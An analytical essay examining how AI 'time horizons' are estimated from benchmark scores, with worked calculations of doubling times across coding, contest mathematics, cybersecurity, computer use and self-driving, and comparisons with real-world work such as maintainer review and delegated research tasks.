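p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here c is the chance of guessing the right answer, which is a quarter for a four-option question and zero for most questions without options. METR estimates how long each task takes a person, then finds the horizon h at which the average of p across all tasks equals the model's actual score. Where results exist for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR fits both h and β.

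If every task takes the same time t and guessing doesn't help, the calculation reduces to one line, where s is the overall score:

log₂ h = log₂ t + ln(s / (1 − s)) / β

On ten-minute tasks, a score of 80% gives a horizon of 50 minutes if the slope is 0.6, but only 22 minutes if the slope is really 1.2. The growth rate suffers too. Suppose the best score rises from 20% to 80% in a year. With a slope of 0.6 that is 4.6 doublings, or one every 2.6 months. With a slope of 1.2 it is 2.3 doublings, or one every 5.2 months. **On a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally long, the measured doubling time is proportional to the assumed slope.**

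The assumption is much safer when task lengths vary widely, because the score then depends mainly on the share of tasks shorter than the horizon. METR's software tasks range from seconds to 16 hours. When METR recalculated the horizons for these tasks from overall scores alone, the results were usually within 25% of the original figures and always within a factor of two.

LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, covers a narrow range of task lengths. METR estimated that its easy problems take about 8 minutes and its hard ones about 40, a factor of five. Success rates fell so steeply between them that the hard problems would have to take 40 times as long as the easy ones to match the slope on METR's software tasks. Five times is 2.3 doublings and 40 times is 5.3, so the slope on LiveCodeBench is about 0.6 × 5.3 / 2.3, or 1.4. As the formula predicts, LiveCodeBench horizons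 grew faster when METR used the shortcut with β = 0.6 than when it used the results for each difficulty level.

METR ran the same check on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Horizons again grew faster with the shortcut, which METR attributes to a lower slope among the strongest models. But a lower slope seems to have the opposite effect. If a high-scoring model has a lower slope, the shortcut underestimates its horizon, so it should make growth look slower. The two sets of GPQA scores came from different sources, which may explain the gap better.

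### Where length does not predict difficulty

A time horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for AI. METR excludes a benchmark from the main comparison if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length raises their odds of failure by less than 28%.

Video questions fail this test. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical videos in these two groups last one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is only about 0.15. Extending the line to 50% gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although no video in the benchmark is longer than an hour.

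Video length may have little effect on success because much of the footage in long videos is irrelevant to the question. To test this, METR ran GPT-4o mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. Length therefore hardly mattered even when only relevant footage was counted. METR suspects that questions about long and short videos take about the same number of reasoning steps.

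Price is no better as a measure of difficulty. SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs, and OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive ones. A "price horizon" in dollars would therefore not have reflected what the model could do. The result surprised METR because the skills involved seem close to those in its own suite.

Task length can also stop predicting success as models improve, which makes the horizon unreliable. On GPQA Diamond, the time experts needed for a question predicted GPT-4 Turbo's success well but Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly at all. Once a model gets most questions right, the remaining failures may come from ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, which have little to do with length. The curve relating success to task length then flattens, and the horizon becomes very sensitive to its slope. For a model that scores 85%, the horizon is 7 times the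 typical task length at a slope of 0.6 and 123 times at a slope of 0.25. Rapid horizon growth near the top of a benchmark may therefore result only from this flattening.

### Measurement differences that look like domain differences

Even where the horizon makes sense, two domains can appear to improve at different rates because of how researchers collected the data, including which dates it covers. METR measures each benchmark's doubling time over the period in which the trend line crosses that benchmark's range of task lengths, so different benchmarks cover different years. Starting METR's software trend in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves its doubling time, so dates alone could make one domain appear to improve twice as fast as another. Refitting both trends over the same months would test for this.

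Guessed human times can affect the measured growth rate just as much. For the AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, Kwa assumed that the longest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest. Kwa then divided each time by the estimated chance that a strong contestant solves the question, which ranges from 98% for question 1 to 10% for question 15. If the later questions are also the longer ones, this adjustment widens the range of times from a factor of 5 to a factor of 49, or from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. A model that goes from solving only the easiest question to solving the hardest therefore gains 2.4 times as many doublings. Without the adjustment, the AIME doubling time would be about seven months instead of about three.

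The adjustment is reasonable because it estimates the total time people would spend before one of them succeeded. But METR did not apply it to its software tasks, because many people failed those for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as lack of effort. Growth may therefore look faster in contest mathematics than in software partly because of this difference in how human failures were handled. Applying the same rule to both domains would show whether the gap remains.

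An error in the slope has a similar effect to an error in the time scale. The best way to correct it is to use results for individual tasks. Where none exist, a second benchmark from the same domain with much longer or shorter tasks gives a rough estimate of the slope, though the two benchmarks' tasks may differ in more than length.

Leaderboards also mix scaffolds and leave out models. Some entries for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, combine a main model with a smaller one that locates buttons on the screen. The earliest model with a LiveCodeBench score was Claude 3 Haiku, and METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would have done much better. Leaving out a stronger early model makes the starting horizon too low, so growth looks too fast. METR found this kind of error on the AIME, where horizons grew faster on scores collected from the web than on Epoch AI's complete set, probably because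 the web data lacked models from early 2024. Researchers can rule out such errors by running the same models with the same scaffold in both domains.

The choice of benchmarks creates the bias that is hardest to remove. People tend to publish a benchmark when models are starting to make progress on it, so a collection of benchmarks may contain mostly fast-moving domains. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, hardly appear in the nine benchmarks. Choosing domains before looking at scores would avoid this bias. Growth after July 2025 comes close to meeting that condition, because METR had already chosen its benchmarks by then.

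### Cybersecurity

Three groups have applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity, which means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, tested models on 552 tasks, from one-second terminal commands to contest problems that took the fastest team 25 hours. Peters, a software engineer without outside funding, estimated most of the human completion times with help from an AI model and gave each model one attempt per task.

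In November 2025, Peters's *extending cyber task horizons* set out plans for repeated attempts, professional time estimates and tasks based on real software flaws. A 2026 study by the research firm Lyptus Research did some of this, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own task suite in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

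| Source | Period | Success threshold | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | 2019 to early 2026 | 50% | 9.8 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | 2024 to early 2026 | 50% | 5.7 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 |
| AISI, from METR's software data | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 |

The two long-run doubling times for cybersecurity, 5 and 9.8 months, differ by almost a factor of two. Most of the difference comes from the start of the trends. Peters's best models had a horizon of six minutes in mid-2025. Extrapolating back from there with a five-month doubling time gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a thirtieth of a second, shorter than any task in the collection. Lyptus puts it at about 30 seconds. These estimates are nearly ten doublings apart, and GPT-2 could do almost nothing useful in cybersecurity,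 so neither long-run figure deserves much weight.

AISI's figures are the best available comparison of growth in cybersecurity and software because they use the same threshold and cover nearly the same period. The doubling time was 4.7 months for cybersecurity and 4.2 months for software, or 2.55 and 2.86 doublings a year. When AISI left out one model at a time, the cybersecurity figure ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which includes the software figure, so the results don't clearly show that the two domains grew at different rates. In November 2025, AISI's estimate for cybersecurity was 8 months, and a comparison made then would have suggested a large difference.

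Cybersecurity horizons started from a lower level. Peters's estimate of six minutes was about a tenth of METR's software figure at the time. Some of that gap came from the measurement, since Peters based many of the human times on those of elite contest teams. Peters agreed, in reply to a comment, that this could have contributed significantly. By early 2026, Lyptus estimated the best models' cybersecurity horizon at about three hours, while METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's software horizon at about twelve.

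Token budgets account for much of the remaining difference. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised from two million to ten million tokens per task. This is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. If the larger budget would not have helped the models of early 2024, the doubling time since then is closer to 4.0 months than 5.7. AISI also limits its runs to 2.5 million tokens and says recent models gain most from higher limits.

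Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then rose well above AISI's trend. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, even with the token limit. The suite's longest task takes 12 hours, so it can't measure how much further Mythos Preview's horizon extends. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The index is evidence of a real jump, but two models are too few to tell whether the growth rate has changed.

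### Computer use

OSWorld scores have risen quickly since METR's study. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, in 2025 people completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems completed just over 40%. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which uses a revised version of the benchmark, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2%.

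These tasks are now too short to measure the best models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 much longer tasks, which take humans a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by matching receipts, emails and bank records, and a new email changes the task partway through. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on the short tasks, completed 20.6% of the long ones.

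The two scores allow the rough check on the slope that METR suggested. The log-odds are 1.62 at 83.5% and −1.35 at 20.6%, and the long tasks take about 48 times as long:

β ≈ (1.62 + 1.35) / log₂ 48 = 2.97 / 5.58 ≈ 0.53

This slope is close to the 0.6 that METR assumed. With a slope of 0.6, Opus 4.8's estimated horizon is about 13 minutes based on the short tasks and about 20 minutes based on the long tasks. These estimates are crude because they treat all the tasks in each benchmark as equally long, but they agree better than one might expect from such different benchmarks.

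If the best systems of 2025 scored 42%, the same method gives them a horizon of about 1.4 minutes. Growing from 1.4 minutes to between 13 and 20 minutes takes 3.2 to 3.9 doublings. If the scores are thirteen months apart, the horizon doubled every 3.4 to 4.0 months, at least as fast as software horizons did over roughly the same period.

So computer-use horizons grew about as fast as software horizons, as the 2025 trends implied, but did not catch up. In mid-2026 the best software horizons were around 12 to 16 hours, 35 to 75 times as long as these estimates for computer use. Models reached horizons of 13 to 20 minutes on software tasks in the second half of 2024, about 20 months before Opus 4.8 reached them in computer use. METR had estimated this lag at about two years.

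The level of a measured horizon depends heavily on how tasks are scored. *OSWorld 2.0* checks an average of 27 points per task, and according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, a task counts as complete only if every point passes. Opus 4.8 passed 54.8% of the points on average. If that share were used as the success rate, its horizon would be about two hours instead of 20 minutes. Full completion fits METR's definition better, because filling in half the boxes on an expense form does not mean having a 50% chance of submitting it correctly.

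The new tasks are harder for reasons besides their length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, though the leading agents scored around 80% on two-minute tasks. With a slope of 0.6 and a typical task length of 30 minutes, the lower success rates imply a horizon of about 7 minutes. The drop also doesn't show the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's software data, so a similar flat stretch is unlikely to explain the fast growth here.

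Faulty scoring affects these figures less than it might seem. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong, either because the scorer rejected a valid answer or because the task was broken. Correcting the same share of failures would raise a score of 42% to 51% and a score of 86% to 88%. At a slope of 0.6, this correction removes about 0.3 doublings from the growth between the two scores. The share of failures that are wrongly scored probably rises as models improve, since every model fails a broken task, and this would push the growth rate back up.

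### Self-driving

METR used a different method for Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. The data come from a website that uses owners' reports and tracking apps to estimate the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over. METR converted this distance into time, assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, then multiplied by ln 2 to get the drive length with a 50% chance of no disengagement. The resulting horizon doubled about 0.6 times a year.

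Under METR's definition of a task, an hour of driving is closer to many short tasks than to one long one, so the driving horizon measures reliability. Reliability may grow more slowly than task horizons do, and software might look just as slow if measured the same way.

The logistic curve can convert growth in software horizons into a fall in the odds of failure. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon divides the odds of failing a task of fixed length by exp(0.6), or 1.82. At a doubling time of 131 days, those odds halve about every 151 days, or five months. Tesla's failure rate halved about every 20 months. The gap between software and Tesla is still a factor of four, so the choice of measure explains little of it.

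Other weaknesses in the data could explain more. Owners choose when to switch the system on, and if they use it on harder roads as it improves, disengagements will fall more slowly than its ability rises. The Tesla trend may also describe one company's progress more than the domain's. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate a horizon.

At the Tesla trend of 0.6 doublings a year, the time between disengagements should have grown by about 80% from July 2025 to December 2026. If self-driving had moved to the software rate of one doubling every 131 days, it would have grown about fifteenfold. Even noisy owner reports could show which happened, provided the mix of city and highway driving stayed the same.

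### Why some domains might really be faster

The leading explanation for these differences is that answers are easier to check in some domains than in others. A program can score attempts for reinforcement learning by running tests on code or comparing a number with the answer key. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that this kind of training drove the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

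Horizons grew quickly in contest mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, which fits this account. Contest mathematics and programming have automatic checks, as do most cybersecurity tasks, where the agent has to retrieve a hidden string of text. Checkability may help explain how fast a domain improves, but it can't explain why computer-use horizons in 2025 were still 40 to 100 times shorter than software horizons, because OSWorld's computer-use tasks have automatic checks too.

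It is hard to use benchmarks to test whether growth rates depend on how easily results can be checked, because nearly all benchmarks are easy to score automatically. Self-driving is the only exception in METR's comparison, and it differs from the other domains in many other ways. A cleaner test would compare tasks from one field that differ only in how easily someone can check the result.

Differences in training data may also explain why growth rates differ. Code and mathematics are plentiful online, while records of office work are not. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that companies rarely share complete workflows, which often contain sensitive data, so a small team wrote about 90% of the tasks. Reinforcement learning on these tasks is also expensive, because it needs many attempts and running Opus 4.8 once on all 108 tasks costs about $7,800. A task can therefore be a poor source of training even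 when its result can be checked.

A simpler version of the data explanation is that models have seen the answers. Peters thought it nearly certain that many of the cybersecurity tasks were in the models' training data. LiveCodeBench can test this explanation because it continually adds new problems, and METR used only those from November 2024 to May 2025. Horizons still grew quickly on these problems, so memorised answers can't account for most of the progress in programming.

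Poor tools seem to explain at least part of the lag in computer use. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures. METR doubted that tools were the full explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks where they can read the page as text.

The most direct evidence comes from testing models on the same tasks with different tools. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) gave models 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The best models scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. With code tools instead, they scored 2 to 3 points higher, at a half to a third of the cost. Most of the lost points came from misreading the screen. Having to use a mouse and keyboard is therefore no longer much of a handicap for the best models on short office tasks.

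Longer tasks expose other weaknesses. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. They devoted less than 7% of their effort to recovering from mistakes. Qian likewise found more failures in planning and checking than in carrying out actions. But in *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) still found click errors among various models' characteristic failures.

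Better tools may therefore have produced some of the growth in computer use since 2025, by helping models that could already choose the right action to click in the right place. This growth is limited because accurate clicking leaves nothing more to gain. If it made up a large part of the total, computer-use horizons should now grow more slowly than software horizons. The slowdown would be measurable on *OSWorld 2.0*, where the score of 20.6% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

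Physical and safety limits remain the most likely reason for slow progress in driving. A coding agent can run a failing test, read the error and try again. A car may get no second attempt, and a cautious driver takes over before anyone learns whether the system would have handled the situation. Testing the same driving system on the road and in simulation would help to separate these limits from a lack of ability. If failures decline as quickly in simulation as they do on software tasks, but more slowly on the road, physical and safety limits are slowing progress. A slow decline in both settings would mean that the cause is the system or its training.

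## Checking benchmark growth against real work

Critics of time horizons often conflate the claim that AI models have much shorter horizons on real work than on test tasks with the claim that their horizons on real work grow more slowly. Either could be true without the other. If the messiness of real work cut every model's horizon to a tenth, horizons on real work would lag the benchmark by 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, but they would grow just as fast. Growth would be slower on real work only if the proportional cut got larger with each generation of models. There is strong evidence that horizons are shorter on real work, but much weaker evidence that they grow more slowly, and some of the data suggest no difference in growth.

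### Messy tasks

METR's test tasks are cleaner than most jobs. A program scores each one, so each needs a clear goal and an answer in a fixed format. The model works alone and rarely has to conserve a limited resource. A single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* broke such differences down into 16 factors and gave a messiness score to every task that takes a person at least a minute.

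Models did much worse on the messier half of these tasks, where none succeeded more than 30% of the time. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the publication Transformer, Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result because the messier tasks are the closest to real software engineering.

That 30% comes from models released in early 2025 or before, and part of it may be due to task length, if the messier tasks also take longer. It also doesn't measure growth. When METR compared the two halves over time, it found no sign that progress on the messier half was much slower or had levelled off. This supports the view that models perform worse on messier tasks but improve at a similar rate. The evidence covers only mild messiness, because a program could still score even the messiest tasks.

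### Whose working hours count

Witkin also objects to the human completion times. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest person on each task. Anyone who didn't expect to be fastest could earn more by working slowly. When METR compared its contractors with its own engineers on issues from its codebase, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

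METR deliberately measures people with little prior context, so that last finding is not exactly an error. But it matters a great deal when interpreting a horizon as an employee's working hours. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's scale could do work that takes an employee who already has the context between two and eight hours.

Witkin argues that correcting inflated human times would slow the measured growth in horizons as well as lower the horizons themselves, because experts would save little time on very short tasks and a lot on long ones. This responds to the common objection that inflated times raise every horizon by the same factor and so don't affect the trend. Suppose experts were no faster than METR's contractors on tasks near GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes, but five times faster on tasks near Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours.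 The correction would remove 2.3 doublings from the 986 days between the two models and lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to 189.

Other evidence in the same essay supports a correction in the opposite direction. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's contractors spent 25 to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead takes up a smaller share of long tasks. If it also takes up 25 to 75% of the time on tasks near GPT-4's horizon, removing it would shorten that horizon and add back 0.4 to 2 doublings, which could cancel most of the correction for expertise. ErnestScribbler could not test whether skill varies with task length, so Witkin's argument remains possible, but there is little evidence on how large the effect is.

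Witkin is also concerned about memorised answers. About a third of the tasks in METR's HCAST collection have public solutions. Memorisation would make horizons longer on the test than on new work, but it would speed up measured growth only if newer models had memorised more solutions.

One reader replied to Witkin that the graph plainly contains some information, and that critics should quantify how far they expect it to apply to other work.

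### Passing tests and passing review

A program can check whether code works much more easily than whether a colleague would accept it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured the difference on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then read 15 of its submissions and found that none could be added to the project without more work. Every one had at least three of five kinds of fault, such as missing documentation or poor formatting. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that fixing those would take a person an average of 26 minutes each.

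The real issues were about as hard for the model as METR's suite would predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on that suite, and with a slope of 0.6 the logistic curve predicts 44% success on tasks of 1.3 hours, close to the 38% it achieved. That 38% implies a horizon of 44 minutes. Under the stricter standard, which judged the whole piece of work, none of 15 attempts succeeded. The true success rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would imply a horizon of 16 minutes. So the stricter standard probably cut the horizon by a factor of nearly three or more.

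Results from one model can't show whether that cut grows or shrinks over time. METR (2026) later asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged, without telling them who wrote each change. The AI changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, working on SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the AI scores by 68% to allow for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests, and their scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones.

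The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores (standard error 5.5), though METR calls this difference weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

Percentage points are a poor way to compare growth in the automatic score with growth in the maintainers' score. Suppose the automatic score rises from 40% to 70%, and maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass. Their score rises from 20% to 35%, half as many points, even though they accept the same share of passing changes as before. Growth on reviewed work would be slower only if that share fell as models improved.

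Some of the gap might also close without better models. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would have a chance to respond to comments. METR thought in 2025 that models might be worse at softer goals, such as documentation, than at core functions, but improving at both about equally fast.

### Work that depends on judgment

Tests that need human judgment throughout give the clearest sign of a gap between benchmark results and real work, but the least information about its growth. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added such tasks to METR's evaluations. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar dataset of rated conceptual arguments when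 it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September.

Models had nevertheless improved. METR rated recent ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

A model's horizon can also grow rapidly while the model still records no successes. With a slope of 0.6, a model whose horizon is a hundredth of a task's length succeeds 1.8% of the time, rising to 3.3% after its horizon doubles. At either rate, twenty attempts would quite likely produce no successes.

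Researchers at OpenAI describe a similar mix of weakness and change in the company's agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, draws on interviews as well as usage data. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model.

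### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate

The same publication has some of the best available numbers on AI progress in real work. OpenAI estimated that from March to October, the share of delegated research tasks its agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These percentages convert into doublings of the horizon through the logistic curve. For the two-to-four-hour tasks:

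March: ln(0.23 / 0.77) = −1.21

October: ln(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.16

rise in log-odds: 1.05

doublings = 1.05 / β

Dividing a rise in log-odds by the slope β gives the number of doublings. The table uses a seven-month period, from mid-March to mid-October. For the four-to-eight-hour tasks, log-odds rose by 1.28.

| Assumed slope β | Doublings, 2–4 hour tasks | Doubling time (months) | Doublings, 4–8 hour tasks | Doubling time (months) |
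|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.75 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.05 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

The doubling time depends more on the slope than on the dates. If the real gap was six or eight months, the 4.0-month figure would become 3.4 or 4.6 months, but changing the slope from 0.3 to 1 more than triples the doubling time.

Fortunately the two bands allow a rough estimate of the slope. Tasks of four to eight hours are one doubling longer than tasks of two to four, so the difference in log-odds between the bands approximates β. It was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, an average of 0.58. With that slope and the average rise of the two bands, the horizon grew by 2.0 doublings in seven months, or one every 3.5 months. This is almost exactly the rate on METR's longer tasks. **Taken at face value, OpenAI's figures show 50% horizons on real research work growing about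 as fast as on the benchmark.**

The horizon on real work is far shorter than on the benchmark. With a slope of 0.6, a 46% success rate on tasks of about 2.8 hours (the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale) implies a horizon of 2 hours and 20 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's suite was about 40 hours, 17 times as long. If OpenAI's researchers were using models of similar ability, the horizon on their own work lagged the benchmark by about four doublings, or 15 months.

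Some of that factor of 17 may arise because OpenAI and METR base task lengths on different people's working times. METR's engineers worked on their own code 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders did. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a task it estimates at two hours could easily be a two-day task on METR's scale. Messiness and stricter standards would then account for less of the gap.

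OpenAI's method also limits what these estimates can show. The November figures probably use the method described in OpenAI's earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI sorts the tasks by how long a person would need, which is estimated rather than timed. A constant error in those estimates would shift the horizon without changing its growth rate. But if the classifier passes more failed work from newer agents because their output is more polished, growth will look too fast.

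OpenAI also excludes sessions whose outcome is uncertain. Those probably include much of the work that is hard to check, so even this sample of real work over-represents tasks with a clear result.

Counting only unaided work also lowers the estimated time horizon. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September had needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeed on 50% of such tasks with help, they succeed on fewer than 25% without it. Assuming the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, this shortens the 50% time horizon by at least 1.8 doublings.

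### The gap at 80% success

Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data and Google's model card for Gemini 4. Forecasters using Epoch AI's capabilities index would project 80%-success horizons for the same models that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculates ratios of 111 and 114 for the scenario *AI 2027*. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast.

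Naam projects an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

The two bands in OpenAI's data can reproduce both the short 80% horizon and its slow growth. This calculation uses the separate slope for each month instead of their average:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
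|---|---|---|---|
| Slope between the bands | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The success curve flattened, so the 80% horizon barely changed while the 50% horizon more than doubled. If the flattening is real, agents became able to do much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Naam's claim of slow growth and the 3.5-month doubling time calculated above could then both be right, at different success thresholds.

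A small change in one success rate would undo this result, however. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the slope would have stayed at 0.69, the 80% horizon in October would have been 36 minutes, and its doubling time would have been 4.7 months. A worse score on long tasks would thus have more than doubled the 80% horizon, so it is risky to extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. OpenAI also tracks other task lengths, and success rates on tasks under an hour would be much better evidence.

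The comparison with *AI 2027* is also difficult because that scenario assumed accelerating growth. Its forecast would exceed task horizons on real work by a growing margin even if those horizons kept doubling at a steady rate.

### Replies to Naam

Naam lists three replies that critics have made. One is that some delegated tasks are impossible, for instance because the agent lacks access to a file it needs. Impossible tasks put a ceiling on the success rate, and this hurts the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible and the slope for the rest is 0.6:

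success on possible tasks needed for 50% overall: 0.50 / 0.85 = 59%

success on possible tasks needed for 80% overall: 0.80 / 0.85 = 94%

The 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 5. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore turn a sevenfold gap into a 33-fold one. Impossible tasks are a weaker explanation for slow growth, because a constant share shortens every model's 80% horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The share would have to rise to explain slow growth.

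Critics also object to the capabilities index, which Naam's comparison uses to predict horizons. The prediction for September does look too high. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, more than three times the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra in November. But using the reported figure instead still leaves a large gap, because 40 hours at 50% corresponds to about eight hours at 80%, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

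The remaining reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam's ratios give a rough idea of how much this could explain. OpenAI's internal horizon differs from the projected frontier by a factor of 133, and from projections for the same models by a factor of 33. Differences between models might therefore account for a factor of about four, and something else has to account for the remaining factor of 33.

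It is harder to say whether real work at Anthropic is improving faster. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under supervision. The share therefore depends on how people use Claude as well as on what Claude can do, and it can't be converted into a horizon. Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's October assessment of the company either, because of Anthropic's redactions.

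### When the delegated tasks change

Researchers choose what to delegate, and this is a problem for every reading of OpenAI's data, including Naam's. As they learn what agents are good at, they can raise the success rate by delegating more of that work, even if the agents haven't improved. They may also hand over harder work as they come to trust agents more, which would lower the success rate.

Success rates differ enough between kinds of work for a change in the mix of tasks to matter. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs trained models. If a band contained only these two kinds of work, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%, raising the share of training-run checks from 10% to 40% would raise overall success from 30% to 47%. At a slope of 0.6, that would look like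 1.15 doublings of the horizon, even though the agents had not improved.

The bias could equally run the other way. OpenAI reported in September that researchers had delegated higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. Sorting tasks by estimated human time corrects for the extra length, but not for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. If the two-to-four-hour tasks of October were harder than those of March by the equivalent of one doubling of length, the agents' true growth would be 2.75 doublings, or one every 2.5 months. If October's tasks were easier by the same amount, it would be 0.75 doublings, or one every 9.4 months.

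This uncertainty is larger than the difference between OpenAI's figures and METR's. The data therefore give no good reason to believe that AI improves more slowly on real research work at 50% success, but they don't rule it out. Running October's agents on a fixed sample of March's tasks would remove the problem.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), a collection of real paid freelance projects, comes closer to a fixed sample. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its result is at least as good as a human professional's. The score covers each project as a whole, and researchers can't change the mix of work as agents improve.

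The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026. The log-odds rose from −3.66 to −0.35, a gain of 3.31 in about twelve and a half months. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, that gain equals 5.5 doublings, or one every 2.3 months. Even with a slope of 1, it equals 3.3 doublings, or one every 3.8 months.

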